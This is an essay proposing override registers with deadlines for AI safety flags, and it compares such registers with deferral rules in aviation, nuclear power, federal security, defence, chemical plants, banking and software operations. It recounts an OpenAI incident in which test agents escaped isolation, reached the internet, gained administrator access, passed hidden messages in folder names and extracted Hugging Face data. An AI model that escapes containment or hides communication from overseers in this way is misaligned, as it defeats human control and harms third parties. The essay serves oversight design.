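At Anthropic, amending the rule that produces a warning is a more formal process than an ordinary decision to go ahead. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose the change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company publishes the new text and a list of changes by the day it takes effect, so outsiders can see an amendment more easily than most overrides. But an amendment can also remove the old requirement, and then nobody owes anything for failing to meet it.

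A review in October 2024 shows how readily a company may choose this course. Anthropic found four ways it had fallen short of the first version of its policy, judged that each posed minimal risk, and changed the policy in response to three of them. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month limit, so it extended the limit to six months, saying that rushing made the tests worse. It had replaced some of the test tasks named in the policy, and the new text clarified whether it could. One set of tests had not been designed to establish a safety margin that the policy mentioned, so the company revised the policy to reflect the difficulty of measuring one. These changes may all have been sensible. Only the fourth shortfall, tests that lacked some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, led the company to track the gaps systematically, which is something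 like keeping a register.

In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed a security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, meaning employees capable of stealing a model. Eight days later, it applied the standard to a new model for the first time. Anthropic says the dangers the standard was meant to address did not depend much on theft by these few employees.

The largest change came on February 24, 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, recounts that earlier versions committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wants to advance those recommendations but "cannot commit to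 following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's reason is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others continued with poor safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose influence and the ability to do safety research. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if either it has a clear lead over its competitors or they all have strong protections that it does not yet match.

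Critics regretted the loss of a fixed point at which the company would have to stop. Chris Painter, the policy director at METR, told *TIME* in February that he worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger grows gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. Crossing a threshold without the required safeguards would have clearly breached the older policy. The new policy instead requires the company to make an argument about risk, and people can disagree about whether that argument is good enough.

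Anthropic acknowledges that when it made the change, it did not yet face the situation it feared, in which pausing would leave less careful rivals ahead. This counts partly in its favour, since a company that revises a promise in advance is not doing so to release a particular model. But two weeks earlier, Anthropic had already reported that it was becoming harder to be confident that its models were below one threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher. It had judged its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, to be below that threshold using assessments "more subjective than we would like".

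Anthropic's current policy has no threshold for automating junior research. Its threshold for automated research requires a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. A separate section on misaligned systems covers some of the same danger, and the company now publishes far more about its risk assessments than it used to. But the research threshold is now much higher. The timing does not show that difficulty with the old threshold caused the rewrite.

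In April 2025, OpenAI provided for a similar change in advance by adding a clause that lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable protections. Fortune (2025) contrasted this with OpenAI's earlier position that it would not release any model above "medium" risk. Under the clause's conditions, which Coggins and colleagues quote in full, OpenAI would have to rigorously confirm the rival's release, conclude that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. If it met these conditions, releasing the model would comply with the framework, so there would be no override to record.

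The law allows companies to amend their safety frameworks but requires a record of the changes. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a materially changed framework, with its reasons, within 30 days, and signatories to the EU code must document how and why they have changed theirs. A company with an override register could go further by judging each open debt against the rule that applied when the flag was raised, so that it couldn't clear the register by rewriting its policy.

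### Outsiders who could read a register

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. According to *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. The following month OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

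If Anthropic kept an override register that ordinary employees could open, the METR staff could presumably read it too. At OpenAI, an assessor's access would depend on the agreed scope. An assessor could compare the register with the company's monitoring alerts to look for unrecorded overrides, which a reader of published reports cannot do. Redacted results could still be useful, because companies can usually publish the number and ages of overdue debts without revealing how a model works. Delaying publication could do more damage than redaction. If an assessor finds in March that a safety repair is overdue and the public learns of it in June, the company may have released the model in between.

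## The case for making every override a tracked obligation

Supporters of override debts would set a deadline for removing the cause of every overridden warning, which none of the three company policies does. Wallich and Douglas (2026), in *Position: We Must Proactively Address AI Safety Debt*, have already worked out some of the mechanisms this would require, although they designed them for a different purpose.

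### A register of gaps in evidence

Wallich and Douglas worry that developers racing to add capabilities often choose safety methods that will not work on more advanced, less transparent models. They think the resulting safety debt is harder to manage than ordinary technical debt because a model's abilities and uses change unpredictably, and closing a safety gap may require solving an open scientific problem. Most of the harm also falls on outsiders, and attackers or the AI systems themselves may exploit any gaps that remain.

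They divide the debt into principal, interest and exposure. If a company leaves a monitoring tool broken, the principal is the work of repairing it, the interest is the extra work that builds up as engineers add systems that rely on it, and the exposure is the harm people could suffer in the meantime. Keeping exposure separate is useful because it can jump while the principal stays the same. If the company doubles the number of agents the tool is meant to watch, more can go wrong, even though the repair takes no more work.

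The register is a set of "debt cards", each linking a safety claim to the evidence for it and the organisation's decision. Suppose a chatbot refuses to write hacking instructions in a test, and its developer claims on that basis that it will not help anyone break into computers. The developer then turns the chatbot into an agent that can run programs and browse the web. The test result is still accurate, but it is now poor evidence for the claim because the test never examined what the model does with tools. A debt card would require somebody to decide whether to test again, restrict the agent or carry on despite the gap in the evidence.

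For a gap that nobody knows how to close, a card can have the status "paydown unknown". There is also a test of whether a gap is containable, meaning that the developer could step in before serious harm occurs:

time until harm > time to detect the problem + time to mitigate it

The July intrusion failed this test badly. According to OpenAI's published timeline, agents regained access to the internet just after midnight on July 8 and first extracted confidential data from a Hugging Face production server about 77 hours later. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19. The company says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. With that warning and a rule that staff pause a run within 30 minutes if in doubt, OpenAI could have contained the gap. But it improved its monitors using lessons from the incident, so the estimate probably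 overstates how well they work.

### Extending the register to overrides

Wallich and Douglas's register tracks gaps in evidence, so using it for overrides would extend its purpose. Every entry would name a person who could explain the override.

The closest thing to a proposal for the extension is an unsigned post on a personal blog, *Release Override Logs Are the Missing Layer in LLM Governance* (2026). It concerns teams that release a new version of an AI product even though it failed an automated check. According to the post, these exceptions become "invisible risk debt" unless the team logs them in a structured way. Each log entry would record who approved the release, on what evidence, and how long the approval lasts.

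In the post's made-up example, an update to a model lowers the share of its claims that its sources support by 1.8 percentage points, more than the limit of 1.0. The on-call lead releases the update to 5 per cent of traffic for about 34 hours. After that the team must test the model again, and it can't expand the release without new approval. The override therefore has a deadline and a compensating measure, but the plan for repair is weaker. The entry lists a fix as "queued", with no owner or date, and doesn't make clear whether the team must withdraw the faulty version when the override expires. The post gives no evidence of how well its design works.

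At least one small software project already has such a rule. Its *Release Exceptions Policy* (2026), for a tool used with AI agents, requires a named approver, a reason and an expiry date for every exception to a release check. Like a deviation permit, the policy limits how long an exception lasts but does not make anyone responsible for the repair.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues more directly for tracking dissent. It calls on AI companies to document safety objections formally, answer them in writing and escalate them outside the management chain that is under pressure to ship. An override debt would add a duty to act on the objection by a set date.

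### How an override register would work

For each override, the person who decided to go ahead opens an entry and records the flag, the decision and the reasons before the end of the shift. If the same alert fires two hundred times for the same reason, one entry with a running count is enough. A false alarm creates no debt, but someone else should check a sample of the dismissals, since calling an alert false is the easiest way to avoid an entry.

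People could also avoid an entry by leaving a flag unanswered. The company could prevent this by recording any flag left unanswered for a day as an override by the person assigned to it. This stretches the meaning of an override, but without some such rule, a team that ignores its alerts would have a cleaner record than one that reads them and overrides some.

Each debt should belong to someone who can get the repair done. An on-call engineer usually cannot, because their shift ends and the fault may lie in another team's software. The entry should still name the engineer who made the decision, but a manager who controls the relevant staff and budget should own the repair. Until such a manager accepts the debt, the engineer's own manager should hold it, so that it has an owner while teams argue over who is at fault.

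A fixed deadline for review, such as 72 hours, is easy to enforce but may have little to do with the danger. The time until harm in the containability test sets the latest possible deadline, since a review is little use after the damage. An event is often a better deadline than a date, as the launch would have been for the testers' doubts about GPT-4o. The safest rule is to set both a date and an event, and use whichever comes first.

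While the debt is open, the company has to limit the exposure with a compensating measure. It might let fewer people use the system, cut off the system's internet access or have somebody read the logs every day. The entry should include the measure and a check that it is still working, because if the measure lapses unnoticed, the company still has the original fault and a record suggesting that the fault is under control.

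Some repairs take longer than expected, so the register needs a way to extend deadlines. The person who made the override should not be able to grant an extension, and neither should anyone whose product launch depends on it. A second extension could require approval from a board committee. It would also help if each extension narrowed what the system may do, so that the company loses something by delaying.

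If the deadline passes and the work isn't done, the system, or the risky use of it, should stop automatically. *SARC* (2026), a design for enforcing rules on AI agents while they run, applies this principle on a much shorter timescale. In one example, with a threshold of €50,000, a flagged action waits up to 600 seconds for a human reviewer, and the system refuses it if nobody answers. OpenAI is working on something similar for its tests, which would end an evaluation if paged staff do not respond within a short time. Abruptly stopping a product that people depend on can also do harm, so a live service might return to its previous version by default.

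Somebody other than the owner then has to agree that the debt is repaid. There are three good grounds for closing it:

- the owner has removed the cause, and a test designed to bring the problem back has failed to do so;
- an independent reviewer has found that the original flag was false;
- the company has withdrawn the system or stopped the use that the flag concerned.

The register should count risk acceptances separately from these.

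### A hypothetical entry for the June 27 alert

OpenAI has not said that it kept a register of this kind. The invented entry below shows what one might have contained on the day on-call staff advised that a hacking test could continue after a network scan.

| Field | Hypothetical entry |
|---|---|
| Flag | June 27: alert for a scan of the internal network, traced to agents using a software server as a message board |
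| Decision | Let the test run continue |
| Decided by, and why | Name of the on-call lead, with a written reason |
| Owner | The manager responsible for the research infrastructure |
| Work owed | Find out how agents in separate runs came to communicate, and what they can reach from the server |
| Compensating measure | Check the server every day for new accounts and newly installed programs |
| Due | June 30, or before cybersecurity evaluations next restart, whichever comes first |
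| Extension | Once, by an executive outside research and product |
| On default | All runs of the test stop |
| Repaid when | An independent team tries to pass a message between two isolated runs, and cannot |

The compensating measure, a daily check, would have taken very little effort. According to OpenAI, agents had created two administrator accounts on the server by the time of the alert. Responders found evidence of the takeover on July 5, after the server had failed, and a daily check might have found it a week earlier. The measure is easy to choose in hindsight, though, and staff who believed that the scan was part of the test might have seen no need for it.

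The due date matters a great deal here. A review finished by the 72-hour deadline, June 30, would have come a day after agents first ran their own commands on the server through an add-on program, but four days before the outage and eleven days before the theft of data from Hugging Face. If the owner had missed that deadline, the other deadline would have held up the restart on July 7. A 30-day review would have been due on July 27, two weeks after the intrusion ended and six days after OpenAI disclosed it publicly.

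A review held on time might still have failed if the owner had been required only to fix the weakness that agents exploited in June. OpenAI fixed it on July 5 and 6, and rebuilding the server also happened to wipe the message board, so the owner could have reported that both problems were gone. On July 6, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed, which would have looked like confirmation. About 35 hours later, agents were on the internet again through a different weakness, and that afternoon they started a new board by hiding messages in folder names.

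The hypothetical entry therefore records the question of how separate agents came to communicate, and it stays open until testers have seriously tried to make them do so and failed. Even then, the testers might not have thought of folder names. They would have had a better chance with a model as capable as the ones in the test, and OpenAI now plans to use its own models to attack its research systems regularly.

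The late-May sighting might never have led to an entry in a register of overrides, since the team may not have decided anything. A register of gaps in evidence might have worked better. The sighting contradicted the assumption that these agents could not reach the internet, which would justify a debt card whether or not anyone had made a decision. The team would still have had to report the sighting to whoever kept the cards.

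### What supporters expect to gain

A register would preserve the reason for a decision after the people involved have moved on. API Evangelist (2026), a website about the interfaces programs use to exchange data, reports that teams with no approved way to postpone compliance with a rule switch the rule off or stop reading the reports. Six months later, nobody remembers whether a suppressed violation was "a considered decision or an accident". At OpenAI, it took only about a week for knowledge of the message board to be lost between the on-call staff and the leaders who handled the outage.

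The second expected gain from tracking overrides is that people can see their combined risk. Suppose each override has a 1 per cent chance of leading to serious harm, independently of the others. An engineer looking at a single alert could reasonably call that a small risk, but over a hundred overrides, the chance of at least one serious harm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Nobody will notice this combined risk unless someone adds up the overrides.

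The total can also show whether a company is keeping up with its repairs. In a steady state, the number of open debts is roughly the number of new ones each week multiplied by the average number of weeks each stays open. A team that overrides ten flags a week and takes three weeks to repair each fault will have about thirty open debts. If repairs slow to six weeks, it will have about sixty, even though it overrides no more flags than before. *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems* (Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu, 2026) similarly distinguishes debt, which accumulates, from the recurring cost of keeping unpredictable agents within bounds. It suggests that managers track such costs on a dashboard and lists "override rate" among the signals to watch, but it does not treat each override as a debt.

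*Release Override Logs Are the Missing Layer in LLM Governance* argues that if a team keeps releasing models that fail the same check, it has in effect abolished the check without changing the written policy. A register would expose this and push managers to enforce the rule or change it openly. Sometimes changing it will be right, since a check that everyone overrides may just have a badly chosen limit.

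Supporters also want an override to require some effort from the engineer who makes it. Without a register, an engineer who stops a run loses hours of work and may have to explain the delay, while one who lets it continue usually has nothing more to do. With a register, the engineer who lets it continue has to spend perhaps ten minutes writing an entry and find a manager willing to take responsibility for the repair. This makes the effort involved in the two choices a little more equal, provided that somebody checks for real warnings dismissed as false.

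Finally, with a due date, somebody who is not trying to finish the run that night would look at the flag again. By then the run has often ended without trouble, but that does not show that the flag did not matter. Barkett and colleagues recommend treating earlier successful deployments as "precedent rather than proof" and asking for fresh evidence of safety for each more capable system. A reviewer who has to explain why the alert fired cannot close the debt by pointing out that nothing happened. Barkett and colleagues also warn that extra accountability mechanisms are unlikely to be enough on their own. They want safety staff to have independent authority to delay or halt a deployment, a standard that a register without enforceable deadlines would not meet.

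If only serious overrides are recorded, somebody has to decide which ones are serious, usually at the moment of the override and with the same limited information. OpenAI's on-call staff did not think the June 27 alert was a reason to stop the run, so they would probably not have classed their own decision as serious. A register restricted to serious overrides would have left it out unless the company already had a rule that classed unauthorised communication between agents as serious. Recording every override avoids relying on the judgment that the later review is supposed to check.

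### When nobody knows the repair

A deadline for a repair makes little sense if the repair would require a scientific advance. If a language model deceives its testers and nobody understands why, a manager's promise to fix it by March means very little. Critics could fairly say that a register would fill with dates everyone knows are fictional, and that people would then take the other dates less seriously.

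The status "paydown unknown" is a more accurate record of such a case. For an override, it would change what the company owes. The manager could promise to repeat the test on the newest version, look for research that might help, and report whether the compensating measures still work, but could not promise to stop the deception by March. After that, the company would owe another review at regular intervals. It can always repay the debt by ceasing to use the model for the purpose that raised the concern.

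This answer works only if the "paydown unknown" status is hard to get and unpleasant to keep, because a manager facing an expensive repair would like to say that no repair is known. Somebody outside the team should have to agree that none is, and the company should not be allowed to give the model more users or more powerful tools while the status lasts. A company trying to sell the model more widely would probably resist that restriction, but without it the status would differ little from risk acceptance.

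### When the harm cannot be repaid

The other, more serious objection is that the debt metaphor is misleading, because it suggests that a company may take risks with other people's safety so long as it keeps good accounts. A borrower who repays a loan with interest leaves the lender no worse off, but if an override leads to somebody's death, no later review makes up for it, and the person who died never agreed to lend anything.

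OpenAI could rebuild its own server, for example, but it could not undo the access to Hugging Face's private data. The June 27 entry would probably not have mentioned Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, agents in an unrelated experiment had used leaked Hugging Face credentials a month earlier, but whoever filled in the form would have needed to know that and see its relevance. Outsiders cannot object to a risk or take precautions against it when the company taking it does not know who is exposed.

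Supporters can reply that the company owes the removal of a danger, and that removing it on time protects people who have not yet been hurt. Without a register, the override happens anyway and the danger lasts longer. This reply is good when the alternative is an untracked override, but much weaker when the company could simply have stopped, because the register may then make going ahead seem responsible.

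The containability test helps separate these cases. An override with a deadline can be a reasonable risk if harm would develop slowly enough for the company to notice and intervene, but if harm could arrive before anyone could react, the company should not go ahead, however good its records are. Once agents could run commands on one Hugging Face server, they needed less than 13 hours to gain high-level control across several clusters of machines. A review due in three days could have helped only before that, while the agents were still confined to OpenAI's systems.

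The test depends on accurate estimates. On June 27 the on-call staff did not know that agents had administrator access, so they had no sound basis for estimating how long serious harm would take. If the register's rules let staff enter an optimistic guess, the run would have continued with a deadline. Staff would have had to stop the run under rules that required evidence that the danger was containable, and could have resumed it only once they had that evidence.

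## How other industries put time limits on deviations

US airlines and nuclear plants already follow rules that require evidence of this kind in advance. An airline may fly with certain equipment broken if its engineers and the regulator agreed beforehand that this was safe. A nuclear plant may run with part of a safety system out of service for a limited time, based on a calculation of the added risk. When the time runs out, the aircraft stays on the ground or the reactor shuts down. Government computer security, defence, chemical plants, banking and software operations have looser rules, though a few of them would suit AI better. These are the rules as written, and people do not always meet the deadlines.

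### Minimum equipment lists in aviation

Every item that affects a US airliner's airworthiness must work before takeoff, unless the airline's minimum equipment list allows an exception. In that list, the airline sets out which items may be out of order, for how long and on what conditions. For example, a flight that will avoid icing conditions can do without de-icing equipment, and an aircraft that will not fly at night may not need a working landing light, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's *Development and Use of an Operator’s MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023).

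A board of FAA specialists writes a master list for each type of aircraft, starting from the manufacturer's proposal. Each airline bases its own list on the master. The airline's list can't be less strict than the master, and an FAA inspector has to approve it. Anyone who wants to add an item must explain, among other things, what the next most critical failure would be, how much extra work the crew would have and what would happen in an emergency.

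Most of the judgments are therefore made before anything breaks, by people who are not trying to dispatch a particular flight. The staff at the gate mainly have to check whether the broken item is on the list and whether they can meet its conditions. Engines, wings and landing gear are never on the list. If an item is not listed, the aircraft cannot fly until that item is repaired.

Each item on the list belongs to one of four repair categories:

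| Category | Time allowed for the repair | Extension the airline can grant itself |
|---|---|---|
| A | Whatever the list specifies for that item, such as a number of days or flights | None |
| B | 3 days | One, of up to 3 days |
| C | 10 days | One, of up to 10 days |
| D | 120 days | None |

The count excludes the day of discovery, so if a mechanic records a category B fault at 10 a.m. on January 26, the airline has until the end of January 29. After that the aircraft may not fly until somebody repairs the fault. An airline that grants itself an extension is expected to tell the FAA within 24 hours. Any further extension has to come from the FAA, which can also withdraw the privilege of extending deadlines from an airline that abuses it.

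Many items also require a compensating measure. For instance, an aircraft whose distance-measuring equipment is out of order might have to stay below about 24,000 feet. Other items require a mechanic to lock a valve shut, or the pilots to follow a different procedure. An airline that skips one of these steps is flying an aircraft that is legally not airworthy, even if the repair deadline is weeks away.

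The FAA expects supervisors to review the number of deferred repairs on an aircraft, the reason for any delay and the estimated date of repair, though it sets no maximum number. It also wants staff to consider how several faults might interact. Airlines need a plan for the parts, people and hangar space the repairs will require. An AI company could likewise reserve engineers' time and computing capacity when it opens an override debt, since a deadline does little if everyone who could do the work is busy with the next release.

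The list applies only until takeoff. If something fails in the air, the crew follows the flight manual and its checklists, and the airline has to repair the fault or properly defer it before the next takeoff. OpenAI's on-call staff on June 27 were roughly like a crew in flight, except that they could have stopped safely at any time. The restart on July 7 corresponds to the next takeoff. Under the FAA's rules, only qualified maintenance staff may normally diagnose a fault to decide whether the list covers it, so an airline cannot defer a problem that nobody has properly identified. OpenAI had repaired its server by July 7, but nobody had worked out why agents in separate runs were communicating.

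An AI company could write a similar list for the safety equipment around its models, such as monitoring tools, filters and logs. The list might allow ten days without a backup log collector, provided the main one works, but forbid running any agent with internet access while the monitoring tool is down. This equipment has a definite working state that engineers know how to restore. A repair category would mean much less for a flag about the model's own behaviour, because there is usually no specification to test a repair against and no spare part to fit.

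### Risk-informed completion times in nuclear power

A US nuclear plant's licence specifies the minimum safety equipment the plant needs to operate. Important systems usually have two or more duplicate sets of pumps, valves or power supplies, called trains. When one fails, the operator has a fixed time to restore it. The *Final Revised Model Safety Evaluation*, a template that Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff use to assess such schemes, gives an example in which the operator has seven days. If the train is still out of service after that, the plant must reach a first stage of shutdown within 6 hours and a later one within 36.

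Plants whose risk models meet the NRC's standards can apply to use a longer, calculated limit called a risk-informed completion time. The calculation starts from the yearly rate of core damage, which is the expected number of accidents per year in which the reactor's fuel is badly damaged. Inspectors use the following formula, from the NRC's *Maintenance Risk Assessment and Risk Management Significance Determination Process* (2026):

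added risk = (current rate − rate with all equipment available) × hours ÷ 8,760

There are 8,760 hours in a year, so the last part is just the fraction of a year that the fault lasts. To find the time allowed, the operator sets the added risk at its limit, 1 in 100,000, and solves for the time:

days allowed = 365 × 0.00001 ÷ (current rate − rate with all equipment available)

Suppose the rate is normally 0.00002 a year and a broken pump raises it to 0.0002. The increase is 0.00018, and the formula gives about 20 days. A second limit, ten times stricter, applies to accidents that release a large amount of radioactive material early, and the operator has to use the shorter time.

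No calculated time may exceed 30 days. The cap matters most for small increases in risk. If the rate rose by only 0.00002, the formula would allow six months, but the plant would still have to finish within 30 days. The cap also limits the damage from a mistake in the risk model.

The operator must take compensating measures once the added risk reaches a tenth of the limit, which in the example happens after two days. It might postpone other risky work or bring in more people to speed up the repair. If the operator can foresee that planned maintenance will pass that point, it must take the measures at the earliest appropriate time.

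Another failure during the repair can shorten the deadline. If a second component broke on day five and pushed the rate up to 0.0005, the plant would already have used about a quarter of its permitted risk. The rest would last a little under six days, so the total time allowed would fall from 20 days to about 11. The operator must recalculate the deadline within 12 hours of an unexpected change, and the days already used still count. A team handling AI safety flags could apply the same principle by letting a second override on the same system shorten the deadline for the first.

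The operator can't use a calculated time if every train has failed and the system can no longer do its job. The operator also may not choose to enter a state in which the core damage rate would exceed 0.001 a year.

NRC staff also require the operator to check periodically that running past the fixed times has added, in total, less than 0.00001 a year to the rate of core damage. In the 20-day example, with a fixed time of seven days, only the last 13 days count towards this total, and they use up about two thirds of the allowed increase. A plant could therefore run for the full 20 days only about once a year.

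An operator might try to gain time by underestimating the risk. Under an NRC procedure, inspectors grade this violation mainly by the difference between the actual added risk and what the plant calculated. If the operator made no calculation, they count the entire added risk as the difference. This rule would be useful for an override register because it makes a careless estimate a violation even if no accident follows.

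Calculated time limits depend on a risk model that matches the plant. In January 2026 the NRC approved a plan to replace several older control systems at the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania with a single digital protection system. According to Constellation's *License Amendment Request to Reinstate and Apply Risk Informed Completion Time* (2026), some of the plant's calculated limits went back to fixed ones until engineers had updated the design and the risk model. Constellation, the plant's owner, asked in July to reinstate the calculated limits, but it excluded four functions because the risk model did not include them.

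AI developers replace their models every few months and have no measured yearly rate for an event such as an agent escaping from a test. A guess would be of little use in the formula because the result is so sensitive to it. In the 20-day example, the correct limit would be two days if the estimate were ten times too low, and more than six months if it were ten times too high. A developer could still copy Limerick's arrangement, in which a short fixed deadline applies by default and anyone who wants longer has to justify it with an analysis that the regulator has accepted. The short deadline would apply again when a new model replaced the one in the analysis.

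### Plans of action and milestones in federal computer security

US government agencies track known security weaknesses in lists called plans of action and milestones. Each entry describes a weakness, the work needed to deal with it, who is responsible and the dates for each step. The entries are much like those in an override register, except that most record weaknesses found by scans and audits, not warnings that someone overrode.

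FedRAMP, the federal programme that certifies cloud services for government use, long relied on such plans. Providers scanned their systems monthly and generally had 30 days to fix a high-severity finding, 90 for a moderate one and 180 for a low one, according to security specialists Lunato and Hughes, who consider the method structurally broken. FedRAMP is now replacing this approach with a newer process. *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2025) already let approved providers drop the formal plans and use the new process, the current version of which becomes mandatory on December 7, 2026.

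The new deadlines depend on how much harm a weakness could do to agencies, whether attackers could probably exploit it and whether they could reach it from the internet. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) lists these times for the class of service with the tightest deadlines:

| Potential impact on agencies | Probably exploitable, reachable from the internet | Probably exploitable, not reachable | Probably not exploitable |
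|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (highest) | 12 hours | 1 day | 8 days |
| 4 | 2 days | 8 days | 32 days |
| 3 | 8 days | 16 days | 64 days |
| 2 | 24 days | 96 days | 192 days |

An AI company could adopt a table like this fairly easily, because it requires only rough judgments, not a failure rate. The company could replace the two questions about attackers with whether the model can act outside the company's own systems and whether the behaviour has appeared in ordinary use. Its first time limits would probably be wrong, but it could adjust them as it learned how quickly problems develop.

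However, FedRAMP only recommends that providers meet these deadlines, while it requires them to track and manage every weakness. A provider can also meet a deadline by reducing a weakness's potential impact instead of fully repairing it, for example by cutting a faulty server off from the internet. FedRAMP distinguishes this from remediation, which eliminates the weakness. If attackers are known to be exploiting a weakness, providers should eliminate it by a date set by the government's cybersecurity agency, even if they have already reduced the danger to almost nothing. An override register would benefit from the same distinction, with one deadline for containing a danger and a later one for removing its cause.

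A provider that ignores the new rules altogether faces a much heavier penalty than one that misses a single deadline. Under FedRAMP's *Emergency Test* (2026), a notice to providers, those that ignore the rules have until March 7, 2027 to comply under a corrective action plan. FedRAMP will notify all agencies of the plan, and after that date it will revoke the certification of any service that still does not follow the rules. Missing a single deadline does not trigger an automatic stop like the one that grounds an aircraft.

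Providers must also treat failures in their process for finding and fixing weaknesses as weaknesses. An AI company that followed the same rule would add a second entry to its override register whenever it missed a deadline, about why it had missed it.

Providers accept some weaknesses and leave them in place indefinitely. They must list these in quarterly reports, according to *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Agencies should use the reports to keep their own plans of action where relevant, such as when an accepted weakness puts their systems at risk. But FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) recommends that agencies generally look at an accepted weakness only when the provider adds it to the list or when the agency reassesses its own use of the service. A risk acceptance can therefore last for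 years without anyone reviewing it.

### Senior signatures for military risks

The Pentagon's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E (2012), concentrates on who may accept a risk and sets no time limit. Engineers rate each hazard by severity and probability, which together place the risk at one of four levels. A programme manager can accept a low or medium risk. A serious risk goes to the executive in charge of a group of programmes, and a high risk goes to the military service's top acquisition official.

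A representative of the people who will use the system must also formally agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. AI safety overrides usually have no such representative, and nobody at OpenAI represented Hugging Face on June 27.

The weak point is the probability estimate. A hazard that could kill someone is rated a serious risk if it is unlikely but possible during the system's life, and medium if it is so unlikely that engineers can assume it may never happen. A disagreement over a very small probability can therefore move the decision from an executive to the programme manager, who has a schedule to keep.

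The standard treats software differently, because past data rarely gives a useful probability of failure. Engineers combine the severity of a possible accident with the degree of control the software has over it, and the result determines how much analysis and testing they must do. Software that can cause a catastrophe without any chance for a person to intervene needs the most. If the team leaves some of that work undone, the programme manager must either fund it or seek formal acceptance of a high risk. AI companies could also grade overrides without a failure rate, by asking how bad the outcome might be and how much the model can do before a person could stop it.

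### Permits for bypassing a safety interlock

In a chemical plant or refinery, a safety interlock is an automatic protection, such as one that closes a valve when a tank is nearly full. Staff sometimes have to switch one off to test a sensor or start up the plant. IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems, allows the process to continue during a bypass only if a hazard analysis has found that compensating measures reduce the risk enough. For the tank, the plant might post a worker at the gauge with the means to close the valve by hand. The standard also requires authorisation and a log of current bypasses.

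Plants usually require a permit to switch off an interlock. The permit states which interlock is off, why, what compensating measure is in place and when the interlock will be switched back on. Many sites limit a permit to a shift or a day and require a more senior signature for anything longer. The incoming shift can check the log to see which protections are off.

Bypass permits suit AI testing well because developers also switch protections off on purpose, as OpenAI did for its ExploitGym hacking tests. The closed test environment was presumably the compensating measure, and it had failed once agents reached the internet in late May. A bypass permit would then have required OpenAI to turn the safeguards back on or stop the test until someone restored the isolation. A company can use a permit without knowing a failure rate or having a scientific understanding of the model, but it has to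 notice that the compensating measure has failed and connect this with the safeguards it has switched off.

### Override rates in banking

Many banks use a credit score to decide which loan applications to accept, but let staff approve an applicant who scores below the cutoff (a low-side override) or reject one who scores above it (a high-side override). Bank supervisors have long expected lenders to record the reasons for overrides and monitor how often staff make them, partly because overrides can conceal discrimination. In 2011 guidance on models, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks that a high rate of overrides is often a sign that the model needs revision.

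The bank tracks the rate of overrides and does not have to follow up on any single one. If the rate climbs, managers have to ask whether the staff or the score is at fault. An AI company could do the same for each of its monitoring tools. If engineers dismiss 95 per cent of the alerts from one tool, either the tool is poor or the engineers have stopped reading the alerts.

After a year or two, a bank can judge its overrides by comparing the default rate on loans it approved despite a failing score with the rate on loans that passed. An AI company can seldom judge overridden safety flags by their outcomes, because serious harm is rare, so it would have to rely on checking a sample of dismissed alerts.

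### Error budgets in software operations

Google's engineers set a reliability target for a service and treat the permitted failures as a budget. With a target of 99.9 per cent, a service that receives a million requests in four weeks has a budget of a thousand failures. In the example policy in Google's *Site Reliability Workbook* (2018), a team that exceeds its budget must halt all releases except urgent and security fixes until the service meets its target again. The team must also write a review of any single incident that uses more than a fifth of the budget, and include at least one top-priority task to address the cause.

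The budget gives developers who want to release quickly a reason to care about reliability, because failures use up their freedom to make changes. They also know the rule in advance, so nobody has to argue about whether a particular release should be an exception.

However, the budget recovers as old failures drop out of the four-week window, whether or not anyone has fixed their cause. It also suits small, similar harms that are easy to count, such as web pages that fail to load. A company could reasonably budget for a chatbot's false refusals this way, but no number of break-ins at other companies is acceptable.

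### Five features compared

| System | Does permission expire by default? | Compensating measure | Who approves | Limit on renewals | Limit on the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum equipment list | Yes, and the aircraft may not fly | For many items | Regulator approves the list, airline staff apply it | One by the airline in categories B and C, then only the FAA | No fixed number, but supervisors review the count |
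| Calculated completion time | Yes, and the reactor shuts down | From a tenth of the risk limit | Regulator approves the method, plant staff apply it | 30 days at most | Yes, on added risk |
| FedRAMP deadlines | No | Can be enough to meet a deadline | Provider; agencies decide whether to keep using the service | None in the deadline rules | None in the deadline rules |
| MIL-STD-882E | No | Engineers try to reduce the risk first | More senior as the risk rises | None | None |
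| Interlock bypass permit | Usually | Yes | Plant management, often more senior for long bypasses | Varies by site | Varies by site |
| Credit-score overrides | No | No | Loan staff, within the bank's rules | None | The bank's own target rate |
| Error budget | No | No | Nobody approves individual failures | None | Yes, and releases halt |

Default expiry is the easiest of these features to bring to AI. It requires a date and a way to stop the system, and stopping a test run is cheaper than grounding an airliner full of passengers. Choosing the right time limit is harder. Airlines and regulators draw on decades of experience with how equipment fails, but an AI company has to start with guesses. Short limits are safer, because a limit that is too short leads to a request for more time, while one that is too long may go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

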